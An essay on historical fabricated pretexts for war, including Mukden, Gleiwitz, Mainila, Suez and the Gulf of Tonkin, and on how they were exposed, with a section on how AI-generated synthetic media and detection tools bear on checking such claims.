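# Fabricated pretexts for war, and what AI-generated evidence changes about exposing them

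## What is a fabricated pretext for war?

A fabricated pretext for war is a justification that rests on an event, document or testimony its makers know to be false or arranged. For example, on the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a message in Polish. The next morning, as German troops invaded Poland, Hitler told the Reichstag that Poles had violated the border fourteen times overnight, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Alleged War Guilt*. The SS had staged the "Polish provocations" on his instructions.

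Lawyers use the term casus belli, Latin for an occasion of war, for the act or circumstance that a state cites to justify fighting. A casus belli may be real, but it becomes a pretext when a government cites it in place of its actual reasons. In *Going to War and Going Ahead with the Law*, the international lawyer James Nafziger (2014) writes of a "false or inadequate pretext". A fabricated pretext is a false one. An inadequate pretext can rest on a real event, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. Austria-Hungary responded with ten demands, drafted in the hope that Serbia would refuse, and declared war although Serbia accepted nearly all of them.

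The term "false flag" is narrower and refers to an act that its perpetrators intend another party to be blamed for. Many fabricated pretexts involve no such act, because there are easier ways to lie about an enemy.

### Five forms

A staged attack does take place, but its planners lie about who carried it out. In 1788 the head tailor of the Royal Swedish Opera received an order for Russian uniforms. Swedes wearing them attacked Puumala, a Swedish outpost on the Russian border, and the Swedish assembly, which had refused to approve an offensive war, gave way to King Gustav III. In *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, the US Army War College researcher Ron Gurantz (2024) recounts that in the 1960s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered using bombings, hijackings and assassinations in the same way, to justify an invasion of Cuba.

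In an invented attack, a government or its press reports violence that never took place, so nobody has to carry out an attack. In 1939 German newspapers reported that Poles had shot at three German passenger planes, one of a long series of headlines that Nafziger calls bogus. Inventing an attack takes little effort, but the people who do it have no wreckage or bodies to show a sceptical visitor.

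Forged documents usually concern plans and secret dealings, which leave little for a camera to record. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt said he had a secret map of Nazi plans to conquer South America. Gurantz notes that the map was a British forgery.

A coached or lying witness claims first-hand knowledge of an atrocity or a plot. There may be nothing for a laboratory to examine, so anyone checking the story has to find out who the witness is, whether they could have been at the scene, and who helped prepare the account.

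The last form, skewed intelligence, is secret information that someone has selected or altered to support a claim that the full record does not. If the information was only selected, every item can be genuine. In August 1964 the Johnson administration reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked US ships in the Gulf of Tonkin for the second time in three days, and it used intercepted messages as vital evidence. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which had supplied the intercepts, later concluded that the second attack never occurred. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) says that the great bulk of the reports indicated there was no second attack, but the NSA had not passed them on.

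### Error, exaggeration and the problem of intent

A justification for war can be false without being fabricated. When the battleship USS Maine blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, a Spanish inquiry blamed a fire in the coal bunkers and a US court of inquiry blamed an explosion outside the hull. Congress and the American press used the sinking to push President McKinley towards war with Spain. At least one of the inquiries was wrong, but that does not by itself show that its investigators lied.

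Exaggeration is harder to classify. In 1941 Roosevelt ordered American warships to pursue German submarines in the Atlantic, and he misrepresented the clashes that followed. In *The Deception Dividend*, the political scientist John Schuessler (2010) argues that Roosevelt wanted to enter the war by that autumn and tried to manufacture events to bring that about. In a roundtable on Schuessler's later book, published by the scholarly network H-Diplo/ISSF, the reviewer Greenberg finds this argument overstated. He sees a "world of difference" between hyping a real incident, such as the attack on the destroyer Greer, and shifting the blame for a war. The distinction is worth keeping because a leader who inflates a real clash misleads the public about its meaning, while a fabricator knows that the clash did not happen or that the other side did not start it.

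It is hardest to prove that leaders knew their claims were false. Leaders can convince themselves of claims that look absurd to outsiders, and Gurantz accepts that Vladimir Putin may have believed some of what he said about a Ukrainian threat before the 2022 invasion. But he treats Russia's staging of incidents and denial of its military build-up as clear deception, because sincere belief cannot explain either.

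Some parts of a government may also know about a fabrication when others do not. The Japanese officers who blew up railway track near Mukden in 1931, as a pretext for seizing Manchuria, acted without telling the government in Tokyo. Sometimes the forger and the user belong to different states. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) papers about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The papers had come from a foreign government, and the US voiced concern about their veracity when it handed them over, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). In that memorandum the CIA accepted the IAEA's finding that the papers were not authentic, but the finding did not establish who had made them or who had known they were forged.

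The Tonkin case shows how long such a question can stay open. Hanyok had access to the agency's own records and still found no "smoking gun". Important items were missing, including the original Vietnamese text of a message central to the White House's case. He inferred "an active effort" to make the intercepts fit the claim of an attack, but he also found that senior officials at the agency, the Pentagon and the White House did not know about the gaps. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a response from within the agency, separates his conclusion that there was no attack from his conclusion that decision-makers did not get the complete record. It calls his argument for the first "even more convincing" than earlier ones. Proving deliberate fabrication generally takes a written order or an insider who ordered the fabrication, took part in it or handled its evidence.

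### Why governments bother

One such insider, Alfred Naujocks, took part in the Gleiwitz operation. In an affidavit for the Nuremberg trial, he swore that his superior, Reinhard Heydrich, had wanted "actual proof" of Polish attacks for the foreign press and for German propaganda (transcript reproduced on the history site PHDN, 1945). The regime ran its own newspapers, but it also had audiences abroad in mind.

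Gurantz lists several such audiences: the public, the legislature, allies, neutral states, and the enemy's own people and soldiers. A government's own soldiers also need a reason to fight. The real grounds for a war tend to mix long-term calculation with guesswork, which rarely persuades anyone that fighting must start immediately, whereas an emergency does. In 1846 President James Polk told Congress that Mexico had attacked without provocation. He left out that American troops had moved into disputed territory, and Congress authorised war despite serious doubts. After Tonkin, Senator J. William Fulbright said "I was hoodwinked," which Nafziger uses as an epigraph.

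Allies can matter as much as legislators. In 1973 Israel knew that an Egyptian attack was imminent but decided not to strike first, because the United States had warned that it would give no support if Israel fired the opening shot. Israel's willingness to take that military risk suggests that who fires first is more than a formality.

A single doubtful incident can persuade many people to support a war before anyone has checked what happened. One explanation that Gurantz reports comes from the political scientist Michael Colaresi. In an emergency, it can be rational for citizens to give their government the benefit of the doubt, because the danger may be real and they can punish the government later if it lied. Another explanation is that some people will back a war only if others do, and a dramatic event convinces them that everyone else is now in favour, even if the details remain in doubt.

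For that reason, the exposure lag, the time from a pretext to its exposure, needs two measurements, one to the first credible public doubt and one to conclusive proof. The journalist I. F. Stone questioned the second Tonkin attack within weeks. The NSA declassified its records on the incident, including Hanyok's study, on 1 December 2005, more than 41 years after the event.

Pretexts do not always work. Germany's claims in 1939, for example, did not keep Britain and France out of the war. Gurantz also concedes that countries have gone to war on very weak excuses, and that leaders may overestimate the value of a good one.

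### What the law requires

Since 1945 the law has given governments another reason to present themselves as victims. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. A state may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence under Article 51 of Chapter VII. The right to self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs" against a member, and lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. The Better World Campaign, which writes on UN affairs, says governments now invoke Article 51 far more often than they used to.

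A claim of self-defence is partly a claim of fact, and the state that makes it carries the burden of proof. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for an attack on it, that the attack was serious enough to count as an "armed attack", and that its own response was necessary and proportional. The court found the evidence of Iranian responsibility insufficient. It also found the evidence inconclusive on whether Iran had laid the mine that damaged a US warship in April 1988, the incident that led to a second round of American strikes. Neither finding implies fabrication. The ruling came sixteen years after the first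 strike, so such a court can set a standard of proof but is unlikely to stop a war.

Fabricated evidence has no legal force, however convincing it is. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, applies this rule to AI in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*. He argues that a fake video of an attack may sway a population, but a state has no right of self-defence without an actual armed attack. He sees no material difference in this respect between such a video and the explosion at Mukden.

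### Four claims to check

Any pretext of this sort can be broken into four claims:

1. The event happened.
2. The accused party did it.
3. The evidence is authentic.
4. The event justifies war.

In a staged attack, the first claim may be true and the second false. In an invented attack, the first claim is false. When the evidence is forged papers or false testimony, the third claim is false. With skewed intelligence, each intercept may be authentic, and someone has to read the rest of the file to discover that the first claim is false. Austria-Hungary's case in 1914 was weakest on the fourth claim.

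The claims differ in how much disproving them weakens the case for war. If there was no attack, or somebody else carried it out, the argument for war in self-defence fails. If a video of the attack is fake, the case loses one piece of evidence, but the attack may still have occurred. IAEA staff compared the format, contents and signatures of the Niger papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the papers were not authentic. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the allegations based on them unfounded but said he remained willing to look at new evidence, VOA reported.

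### Where AI comes in

AI mainly affects the third claim, because it can produce files that look or sound like evidence but not the event itself. However, people far from a border learn about events there almost entirely through files, so a convincing fake can also lead them to believe the first two claims for a while.

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or documents that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. When Nasu wrote, in the weeks around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, "deepfake" chiefly meant replacing one person's likeness with another's in recorded footage. He mentions the generative adversarial network, a technique that trains two programs against each other. One produces images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and each improves in response to the other. Many later generators use diffusion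 instead. During training, the program is given real pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a written description, so it needs no original footage of the scene.

Current AI generators can produce realistic video with matching speech and sound, and can imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Image generators can render readable text, so they can make what looks like a scanned letter or military order, with letterhead, stamp and signature. They can also make fake satellite photographs of damage or troop columns. Fabricators can use these tools for several of the older forms of pretext, such as by adding footage to an invented attack or generating a false witness instead of using a real person.

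Checkers can use open-source investigation, which means testing claims with publicly available material such as videos, maps, satellite images and file data. File data includes metadata, which is stored with a file and records details such as when and on what device it was made. Metadata can be edited, so investigators also look for provenance, the documented history of an item from its making to its presentation as evidence. Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, meant to build provenance into the file. They usually follow a technical standard called C2PA. A detector analyzes the item itself and estimates the probability that AI made or altered it. Detectors sometimes flag authentic items and miss ones that AI made or altered.

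The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. A government that staged an attack can use this advantage to dismiss a genuine recording that exposes the staging.

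## How were the staged incidents of 1931, 1939 and 1956 exposed?

Japanese officers, the German SS and the Soviet government each staged an incident in the 1930s to justify an attack, and in 1956 Britain, France and Israel arranged one together. Outsiders doubted all four official stories within days. Proof took years or decades to emerge, and most of it came from people and documents that the governments responsible no longer controlled.

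### Mukden, September 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, a small charge exploded on the South Manchurian Railway just north of Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. Japan owned the line and stationed its Kwantung Army along it. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks and held the city by morning. In Geneva the next day, the Japanese delegate told the Council of the League of Nations that his government had taken all possible steps to stop a local incident from having undesirable consequences. Meanwhile, the army was advancing on towns as far away as Changchun and Kirin.

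Hayashi Kyujiro, the Japanese consul general in Mukden, was among the first to recognize the deception. On 19 September he cabled Tokyo that he believed the army had planned the whole incident. A director of the railway company had told him that soldiers were keeping its repair crew away from the damaged track. The cable stayed secret until after the Second World War, so the Chinese government could not use it when it denied the accusation and appealed to the League.

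The League sent a commission led by a British peer, the Earl of Lytton. It reached Manchuria in April 1932, seven months after the explosion, when the Japanese army had already set up a puppet state there. By then the commission could learn little from the track, so it relied mainly on testimony. Lieutenant Kawamoto said that he had been on patrol nearby with six men, had heard the explosion and had found a 31-inch gap in one rail. The southbound express from Changchun then swayed as it crossed the gap, but it recovered and reached Mukden on time, at 10.30 p.m.

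The commission accepted in its report that there had been an explosion on or near the line. But whatever the damage was, it had not stopped the train from arriving on time, and the commission concluded that it could not justify military action. It also found that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence. The commission did not say who had set off the charge or establish that the explosion was staged, and it left open the possibility that officers on the spot had sincerely believed they were defending themselves.

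The commission finished its work in Peiping, now Beijing, on 4 September 1932, after five months of travel in Japan, China and Manchuria, according to *After the Enquiry*, an online history of the crisis. The League published the report in early October. New Zealand's Evening Post reported in *Lytton Report* (1932) that Colonel Homma, a Japanese War Office spokesman, said the report's clever wording concealed a cowardly attack on Japan. In February 1933 Japan cast the only vote against the League's findings, which drew on the report, and then left the League.

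The plot itself came out after Japan's defeat. At the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, a former major general, Tanaka Ryukichi, testified that several of the planners had told him about it. Tanaka had reason to please the prosecutors, who never charged him, but he was not their only witness. Morishima Morito, a diplomat at the Mukden consulate, described being called to the army's intelligence office on the night of the explosion. When he urged negotiation, Major Hanaya Tadashi drew his sword and threatened to kill anyone who interfered. In November 1948, the judges concluded that officers of the General Staff and the Kwantung Army had planned the incident.

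In 1956 Hanaya published his account in a Japanese magazine. He named Kawamoto, the lieutenant whose story had gone into the Lytton report, as the man who set off the charge. He also explained why the train had still arrived on time, which had made the commission doubt the Japanese case. The plotters had not wanted to derail the train, so they calculated how long a gap in the rail a fast train could cross on straight track and chose the amount of explosive accordingly.

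The false account of the 1931 explosion still appears in some places. The Library of Congress's *Situation in Manchuria*, a catalogue entry for the Lytton report, attributes the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

### Gleiwitz, August 1939

The raid on the Gleiwitz radio station was one of several incidents that the SS staged along the Polish border just before the invasion, under the name Operation Himmler. German newspapers covered it prominently, but their story had obvious gaps. In *Der Überfall auf den Sender Gleiwitz im Jahre 1939* (1962), the German historian Jürgen Runzheimer notes that the main report of 1 September claimed that police had captured all the attackers and killed one. According to a later government White Book, border guards had driven the attackers off. The regime never published a photograph of a prisoner, held a trial or named the dead man.

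The location also made a Polish raid implausible. The nearest stretch of border was 5 km from the transmitter, with bunkers, a strong guard, open country and towns in between. Raiders could have slipped across in the woods further north, but those were 13 km away. To attack at 8 p.m., they would have had to cross in daylight and then pass guarded bridges in a district full of German troops. Germany brought American correspondents to the scene the next day but let no neutral party investigate in detail.

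Evidence from inside the German state emerged at Nuremberg in late 1945, first from Erwin von Lahousen, who had run the sabotage division of the Abwehr, German military intelligence. He testified that in mid-August 1939 his division and another received orders to supply Polish uniforms, equipment and identity cards for an "Undertaking Himmler" (PHDN). A man from the SS or its intelligence service, the SD, collected them. When the first army communiqué reported a Polish attack, a colleague read it aloud and said they now knew what the uniforms had been for (PHDN). Under cross-examination the next day, Lahousen added that his division's war diary recorded the request and his amazement that Himmler needed Polish uniforms (PHDN).

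The prosecution then read out Naujocks's affidavit, document 2751-PS, which he had signed on 20 November, the day the trial opened. He swore that around 10 August Heydrich, the head of the SD, had ordered him to simulate a Polish attack on the radio station with five or six men and a Polish-speaking German who would make the broadcast. He waited in Gleiwitz for two weeks. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, told him about a separate incident in which a company of Germans would pose as Polish soldiers. Müller had 12 or 13 condemned criminals for it. A doctor would give them fatal injections, and the SS would then shoot them, dress them in Polish uniforms and leave them as proof of the attack. Müller called these men "Canned Goods" and was to give Naujocks one for the radio station, as PHDN records.

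Heydrich telephoned the code word at noon on 31 August. In *Statement Alfred Naujocks*, Naujocks describes receiving a man in civilian clothes who was unconscious but still breathing, with blood all over his face. He had the man laid at the station entrance. His party then took the station, broadcast for three or four minutes, fired a few shots and left.

No other member of the raiding party gave evidence to the court, and Naujocks had reasons to slant his account. He had been in Allied hands since October 1944 and could expect questions about his own crimes. He said that Heydrich, who had died in 1942, gave the order and that Müller, who had disappeared, supplied the victim. He described the raid in a few sentences and did not mention the station's staff, its guards or the difficulty of getting in.

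Lahousen could not fill these gaps, because he knew about Gleiwitz only from his chief, Admiral Canaris. He told the court that he still could not say exactly what had happened there. The evidence that the SS obtained Polish uniforms is much better than the evidence that anyone wore them at the radio station. Runzheimer cites two diary entries from 17 August 1939, in which Canaris recorded Heydrich's request for the uniforms and General Halder, the army's chief of staff, noted that Canaris had to find 150 of them. That many uniforms would fit an operation by a company, not a raid by half a dozen men. Runzheimer connects them with the border incident near Hohenlinde that Müller described. A former SS man named Grzimek gave further details of that incident in 1947. Popular accounts often merge the two incidents and put the Gleiwitz raiders in Polish uniforms.

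The affidavit could not settle the matter, so Runzheimer wrote to policemen, neighbours and a former head of the station, and questioned Naujocks. The former head had moved to another post in June 1939, but his wife still lived on the site. In 1949 he had written down what the staff told him. Five men in civilian clothes had come in shortly before 8 p.m., tied the staff's hands with thin cord and taken them to the cellar. They broadcast through a microphone the station kept for announcing interruptions during thunderstorms. The manager's wife heard clicking on the radio and told her husband that someone was fooling about in the transmitter room. He went over, was confronted with a pistol and ran home to call the police.

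The most incriminating evidence concerned the guards. Regular police guarded the station until the afternoon of 31 August, when an SS officer brought an order from Berlin to withdraw them. Wilhelm Schade, the acting police president in Gleiwitz, refused to act without confirmation from Himmler's office. His widow remembered that the confirmation came by teleprinter or urgent telephone call. A much smaller guard of a commander and three men then took over. The commander sat in the transmitter room for the hour before the raid, and his men claimed to have noticed nothing on the floodlit grounds until they heard a shot. A policeman who cycled over within about ten minutes found the Gestapo already there and could not get in. The Gestapo later threatened at least one employee with a concentration camp if he talked.

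This is strong corroboration, because Naujocks had not mentioned the change of guard and said he did not know the station had one. Only someone with authority over the police could have arranged the change. Runzheimer concluded that the SD was responsible and that Naujocks had led the raid.

But he did not believe Naujocks about the dead man. The entrance was lit, next to a pavement and in front of a block of flats, so leaving a body there before the raid would have been reckless. According to the former station head, two employees recognised the victim as the raider who had guarded them in the cellar. His companions had left him behind, and an SD man who supposedly happened to be passing had shot him. A policeman, Schliwa, saw the body indoors and thought nobody had carried it in, because the only blood was on the floor in front of its chest.

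Runzheimer's version also has weaknesses, because the four employees on whom it depended were dead or missing by the time he wrote, and he had their story second-hand. Later researchers identified the victim as Franciszek Honiok, a Silesian farmer with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. In their account the Gestapo drugged him before he was shot, which is closer to what Naujocks swore. The SS was responsible whichever version of the killing is right.

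### Mainila, November 1939

Three months later the Soviet Union accused Finland of an artillery attack. In *Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (1939), Vyacheslav Molotov wrote that seven shots from Finnish territory had hit Soviet troops near the border village of Mainila at 3.45 p.m. on 26 November, killing four men and wounding nine. He demanded that Finland pull its troops back 20 to 25 km from the border near Leningrad. The next day Pravda's *Outrageous Provocation of Finnish Warmongers* (1939) repeated the casualty figures and reported that the district headquarters had sent a colonel to investigate, but it blamed Finland before he had delivered his findings.

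*Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow* (1939), the Finnish reply of 27 November, states that Finnish border guards heard seven shots and could see where they fell, close to the village and about 800 metres from the frontier across an open field. The guards placed the gun on the Soviet side, 1.5 to 2 km south-east of the explosions. The border post had entered the shots in its official record as they happened, before Moscow had accused anyone, so the entry was hard to dismiss as an excuse that Finland had invented afterwards.

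The reply suggested that there had been an accident during firing practice, which gave the Soviet government a way out. It also proposed that the two countries' frontier commissioners hold a joint inquiry under their 1928 convention. Marshal Mannerheim, who chaired Finland's defence council, signed a statement that Finland's heavy artillery was at least 50 km from the border and its nearest light battery 20 km away. An editors' note to *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*, an American diplomatic telegram, summarises the statement. Mannerheim was hardly a neutral witness, but inspectors could have checked his claim about where the guns were.

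In his second note, on 28 November, Molotov called the Finnish denial an attempt to mislead public opinion. He ignored the offer of an inquiry and declared that the Soviet Union no longer considered itself bound by its non-aggression treaty with Finland. Yrjö-Koskinen repeated the offer on 29 November. Soviet forces invaded the next day.

Foreign readers could see Finland's account as well as Moscow's. *Alleged Shelling by Finns Across Frontier* (1939), in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, carried the Finnish denial on 28 November, along with a spokesman's suggestion that the Russians might have died in an accident which their government then blamed on Finland. By December the American journalist John Gunther was calling the incident clumsy and obviously fabricated. The Soviet Union meanwhile set up a "Democratic Republic of Finland" in a captured border town and signed a treaty with it.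 When Finland appealed to the League of Nations, Moscow refused to attend, saying that those appealing were "not the genuine representatives of the Finnish people" (League of Nations, 1939). The League expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December.

None of this led the Soviet Union to open its files. Nikita Khrushchev came closest to an admission in memoirs that appeared in the West in 1970. He wrote that the Soviet side had fired first, then mentioned another version in which the Finns had. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found no casualties for the days in question in declassified daily reports from units in the area, and concluded that the shelling of Soviet troops was staged. The private papers of Andrei Zhdanov, the party leader in Leningrad, contained evidence of the planning.

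Aptekar's search tested the Soviet claim of four deaths, which the Finnish guards had no way to check. They could report where a gun had fired and where its shells landed. An army counts its dead in pay, supply and replacement records, so deaths invented for a diplomatic note would not automatically appear in the regiment's records. Missing casualties would not prove who fired, though, and the border post's record is better evidence of that.

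### Suez, October 1956

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Britain and France planned to attack him but lacked a suitable excuse. In *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*, the historian Avi Shlaim (1997) recounts how a French general, Maurice Challe, proposed one to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, on 14 October. Under his plan, Israel would attack Egypt in Sinai and threaten the canal. Britain and France would then occupy the canal zone, ostensibly to separate the two armies.

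Representatives of the three countries met secretly at a villa in Sèvres, outside Paris, from 22 to 24 October. The Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, resented a plan in which Israel would look like the aggressor while Britain posed as a peacemaker. Challe suggested a false flag, in which Israel would fake an Egyptian air raid on the Israeli city of Beersheba. Ben-Gurion refused, saying he could not lie to the world. He agreed instead to a real attack, large enough to give Britain and France an excuse to intervene.

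The resulting protocol had seven articles and a timetable. Israel would attack on the evening of 29 October. The next day Britain and France would call on both sides to stop fighting and withdraw ten miles from the canal. Egypt alone would also have to accept Anglo-French occupation of key positions, a demand that Shlaim says the drafters included to make sure Egypt refused. If Egypt refused, Britain and France would attack it early on 31 October, and Israel would not have to comply with their call either.

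The Israeli invasion that Britain and France cited was therefore real, and nobody pretended that the troops were anyone else. Britain and France lied about having arranged the invasion, so exposing them required proof of what their ministers had agreed beforehand.

Ben-Gurion had created that proof. He did not trust the British and wanted their commitment in writing, so he proposed a formal record, which a secretary typed in three copies. The two British officials present, Patrick Dean and Donald Logan, had not expected a document, but Dean signed it subject to his government's approval. Eden was dismayed and sent both men back to Paris the next day to persuade the French and Israelis to destroy their copies. They were locked in a reception room at the French foreign ministry until four in the afternoon, when the foreign minister, Christian Pineau, told them that neither government would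 agree. Ben-Gurion had already flown home with his copy.

Eden ordered officials to collect the British copy of the protocol and the Foreign Office's translation for destruction. To avoid leaving new traces, he ratified the agreement in a letter sent only to the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, and did not mention the protocol by name. Mollet, however, forwarded a copy of the letter to Ben-Gurion. The foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had attended the first day at Sèvres, but his top-secret minute of 24 October, on a meeting with Pineau in London, covers talks at the United Nations and contains no hint of Sèvres. A historian who had only such British papers could have failed to discover the plot.

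Rumours of the meeting were circulating in Paris within days, but Eden told the House of Commons that he had "no foreknowledge" of the Israeli attack (The Irish Times, *Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*). He maintained this denial for the rest of his life.

Participants gradually contradicted him. Shimon Peres, who had been at Sèvres as a senior Israeli defence official, was the main source for a Hebrew book in 1965. Anthony Nutting, a British minister who had resigned over the plan, published *No End of a Lesson* in 1967. Pineau and the Israeli general Moshe Dayan published their accounts in 1976, and Pineau's included an annotated version of the protocol. Logan saw a copy of the protocol at the Israeli embassy in London and helped the historian Keith Kyle publish an English translation in 1991. The original stayed locked in Ben-Gurion's archive until 1996,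 when Israel let the BBC photocopy it for a documentary. Peres, by then foreign minister, agreed only after the British and French governments wrote that they did not object.

By 1996 historians already knew what the protocol contained, but the signed original still mattered because the participants' memoirs were self-serving in different ways. Lloyd wrote that he had tried to make clear to the Israelis that a three-way agreement to attack Egypt was impossible. Israeli participants glossed over Ben-Gurion's role in proposing that the deal be put in writing. One French official claimed that his country had joined in to save Israel, which Shlaim finds wholly unconvincing. The protocol is much harder to reinterpret than these recollections because it is a timetable with three signatures, drawn up five days before the war.

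### Why the proof came when it did

Many people knew or guessed the truth early and did not publish it. Hayashi reported his suspicion in a secret cable. The Abwehr's division chiefs realised what their uniforms had been for as soon as they read the communiqué. The Gestapo kept a police lieutenant at Gleiwitz out of the inquiry, and he told his family that evening that something was not right. Nutting made his opposition public by resigning, but waited more than ten years to describe the collusion. The rumours in Paris were the closest to a leak early enough to matter, but no document accompanied them.

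This changed in two of the cases when Germany and Japan surrendered. Foreign prosecutors then had custody of participants and files, and officers had little left to protect by staying silent. Hitler had counted on victory to prevent such scrutiny. According to notes of his speech to senior commanders on 22 August 1939, he promised them a propaganda pretext and said that nobody would later ask the victor whether he had told the truth.

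The Soviet Union was among the victors of 1945, and historians could search its unit reports only after the state collapsed. Hanaya's confession depended less on defeat, since no court compelled it. But by 1956 the army he had served no longer existed, and the tribunal had already found that officers of that army planned the explosion.

Britain had no occupation or revolution after Suez, and Eden's party stayed in office until 1964. The proof survived because Eden had needed partners, and one of them distrusted him enough to keep a signed copy of their agreement abroad.

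## How did skewed intelligence, forged papers and false witnesses come to light?

The United States went to war in Vietnam, and twice against Iraq, partly because of intercepted radio messages, the testimony of a fifteen-year-old girl, a bundle of letters and the stories of an asylum seeker. None of this evidence required a staged attack. In all four cases, someone who had examined the evidence doubted it before the American bombing began.

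### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

The first clash in the Gulf of Tonkin, on 2 August 1964, was real. Three North Vietnamese torpedo boats approached the destroyer USS Maddox in daylight, and the Maddox fired first, according to a reconstruction in the Los Angeles Times (1985). Photographs show the boats in action, and an American admiral kept a dud shell from one of them. On the night of 4 August, the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds. James Stockdale, a navy pilot overhead, later wrote that he saw nothing but "black sea and American firepower".

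Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, had doubts within an hour. He and his officers eventually realised that most of the "torpedoes" on their sonar were the noise of their own propellers reflecting off the rudders when the ships turned hard. In a cable at 1.27 p.m. Washington time, he warned that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful", blamed freak weather and over-eager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action (John Prados, *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, 2004). He also wanted aircraft to search for wreckage in the morning, but the United States bombed North Vietnam before anyone had searched.

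Accounts differ on what President Johnson knew. According to DocsTeach, a US National Archives teaching site, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not tell him about the captain's doubts. Hanyok writes in his 2001 NSA study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, that Johnson demanded immediate proof because doubts were spreading through the administration. The NSA's intercepts seemed to provide that proof.

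### How the intercepts became an attack

Hanyok traced the error to a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam. On the afternoon of 4 August it picked up part of a North Vietnamese message telling three boats to prepare for "military operations". The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a voyage, but the Marines sent a top-priority warning of a possible attack on the destroyers. A navy post at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling a damaged boat. It sent its report at a lower priority, two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. By then the Marines had in effect corrected themselves, reporting almost at the moment the destroyers opened fire that the torpedo boat in their warning was waiting for a tow.

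That afternoon in Washington, the NSA issued a translation that looked like North Vietnam's own account of the battle. In it, an unnamed naval authority claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five facts that convinced them of an attack, and two came from this one translation.

Hanyok found that the NSA had joined two separate messages. In San Miguel's version of the first, the North Vietnamese had lost "two comrades", not two ships, and they were probably casualties from 2 August. The second described enemy aircraft falling into the sea, probably American flares seen from the coast. The first message was also written too early to describe the result of the supposed battle. It was ready for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and its contents had already come through another station, so its author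 must have written it at about the time the battle supposedly began.

The story survived without anyone inventing an intercept. When it became clear that the boats in the original warning were under repair, NSA analysts suggested that others had come from a base at Quang Khe. Those boats would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58 per cent above their top speed, to reach the destroyers in time. A message saying "when you meet the enemy", which concerned some future clash, appeared in an NSA summary as "Khoai had met the enemy".

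The selection was most severe in a chronology the agency completed in October 1964. Hanyok identified 59 NSA and field reports relevant to 4 August, and the chronology contained six of them. All six could suggest that North Vietnam was planning or carrying out an attack. The other 53 included reports that North Vietnamese sailors spent the night salvaging two damaged boats, did not know where the destroyers were, and had orders to keep away from them. Someone reading only the six would reasonably conclude that there had been a battle. The chronology also left out a North Vietnamese summary of the week's fighting, which covered 2 and 5 August but not the 4th.

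Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other American destroyers fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters. The Joint Chiefs ordered a search for the next morning. The searchers found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

### From Stone's newsletter to the NSA's release

Congress acted on the official version within three days. Senator Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, urged his colleagues to support Johnson's request for authority to use force. Two Senate committees sitting together approved the resolution 14 to 1 (Levin Center, *Portraits in Oversight Fulbright Investigation*, 2024). On 7 August the House passed it 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2.

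On 24 August, twenty days after the supposed battle, Stone (1964) noted in *What Few Know About the Tonkin Bay Incidents* that the only proof the government had produced was one bullet in a destroyer's hull. He relied only on official statements and a Senate speech that the newspapers had ignored. In that speech Wayne Morse, one of the two opponents of the resolution, revealed that American warships had been nearby when South Vietnamese vessels shelled two North Vietnamese islands on 31 July. Stone showed how little evidence there was for the second attack, though he did not show that it was imaginary.

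Fulbright reopened the matter on 20 February 1968, when he questioned McNamara behind closed doors with what he said was the purpose of "establishing the truth" about the incidents. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Gulf of Tonkin, The 1964 Incidents* (1968), a transcript of the hearing, records that each side was withholding a study from the other. McNamara wanted the committee staff's report, and Fulbright wanted a Pentagon evaluation of how commanders had handled the crisis. McNamara then cited intercepts from an "unimpeachable source", but he would not leave copies because the committee's staff lacked the necessary clearance.

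According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, its staff wrote a report accusing McNamara of misleading the committee, and naval witnesses cast doubt on the official account. The committee released McNamara's testimony within days but never published a final report, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. In one closed meeting, Senator Albert Gore Sr. spoke of the consequences if Congress had been "misled by pretext into a war". The committee kept these discussions secret until 2010.

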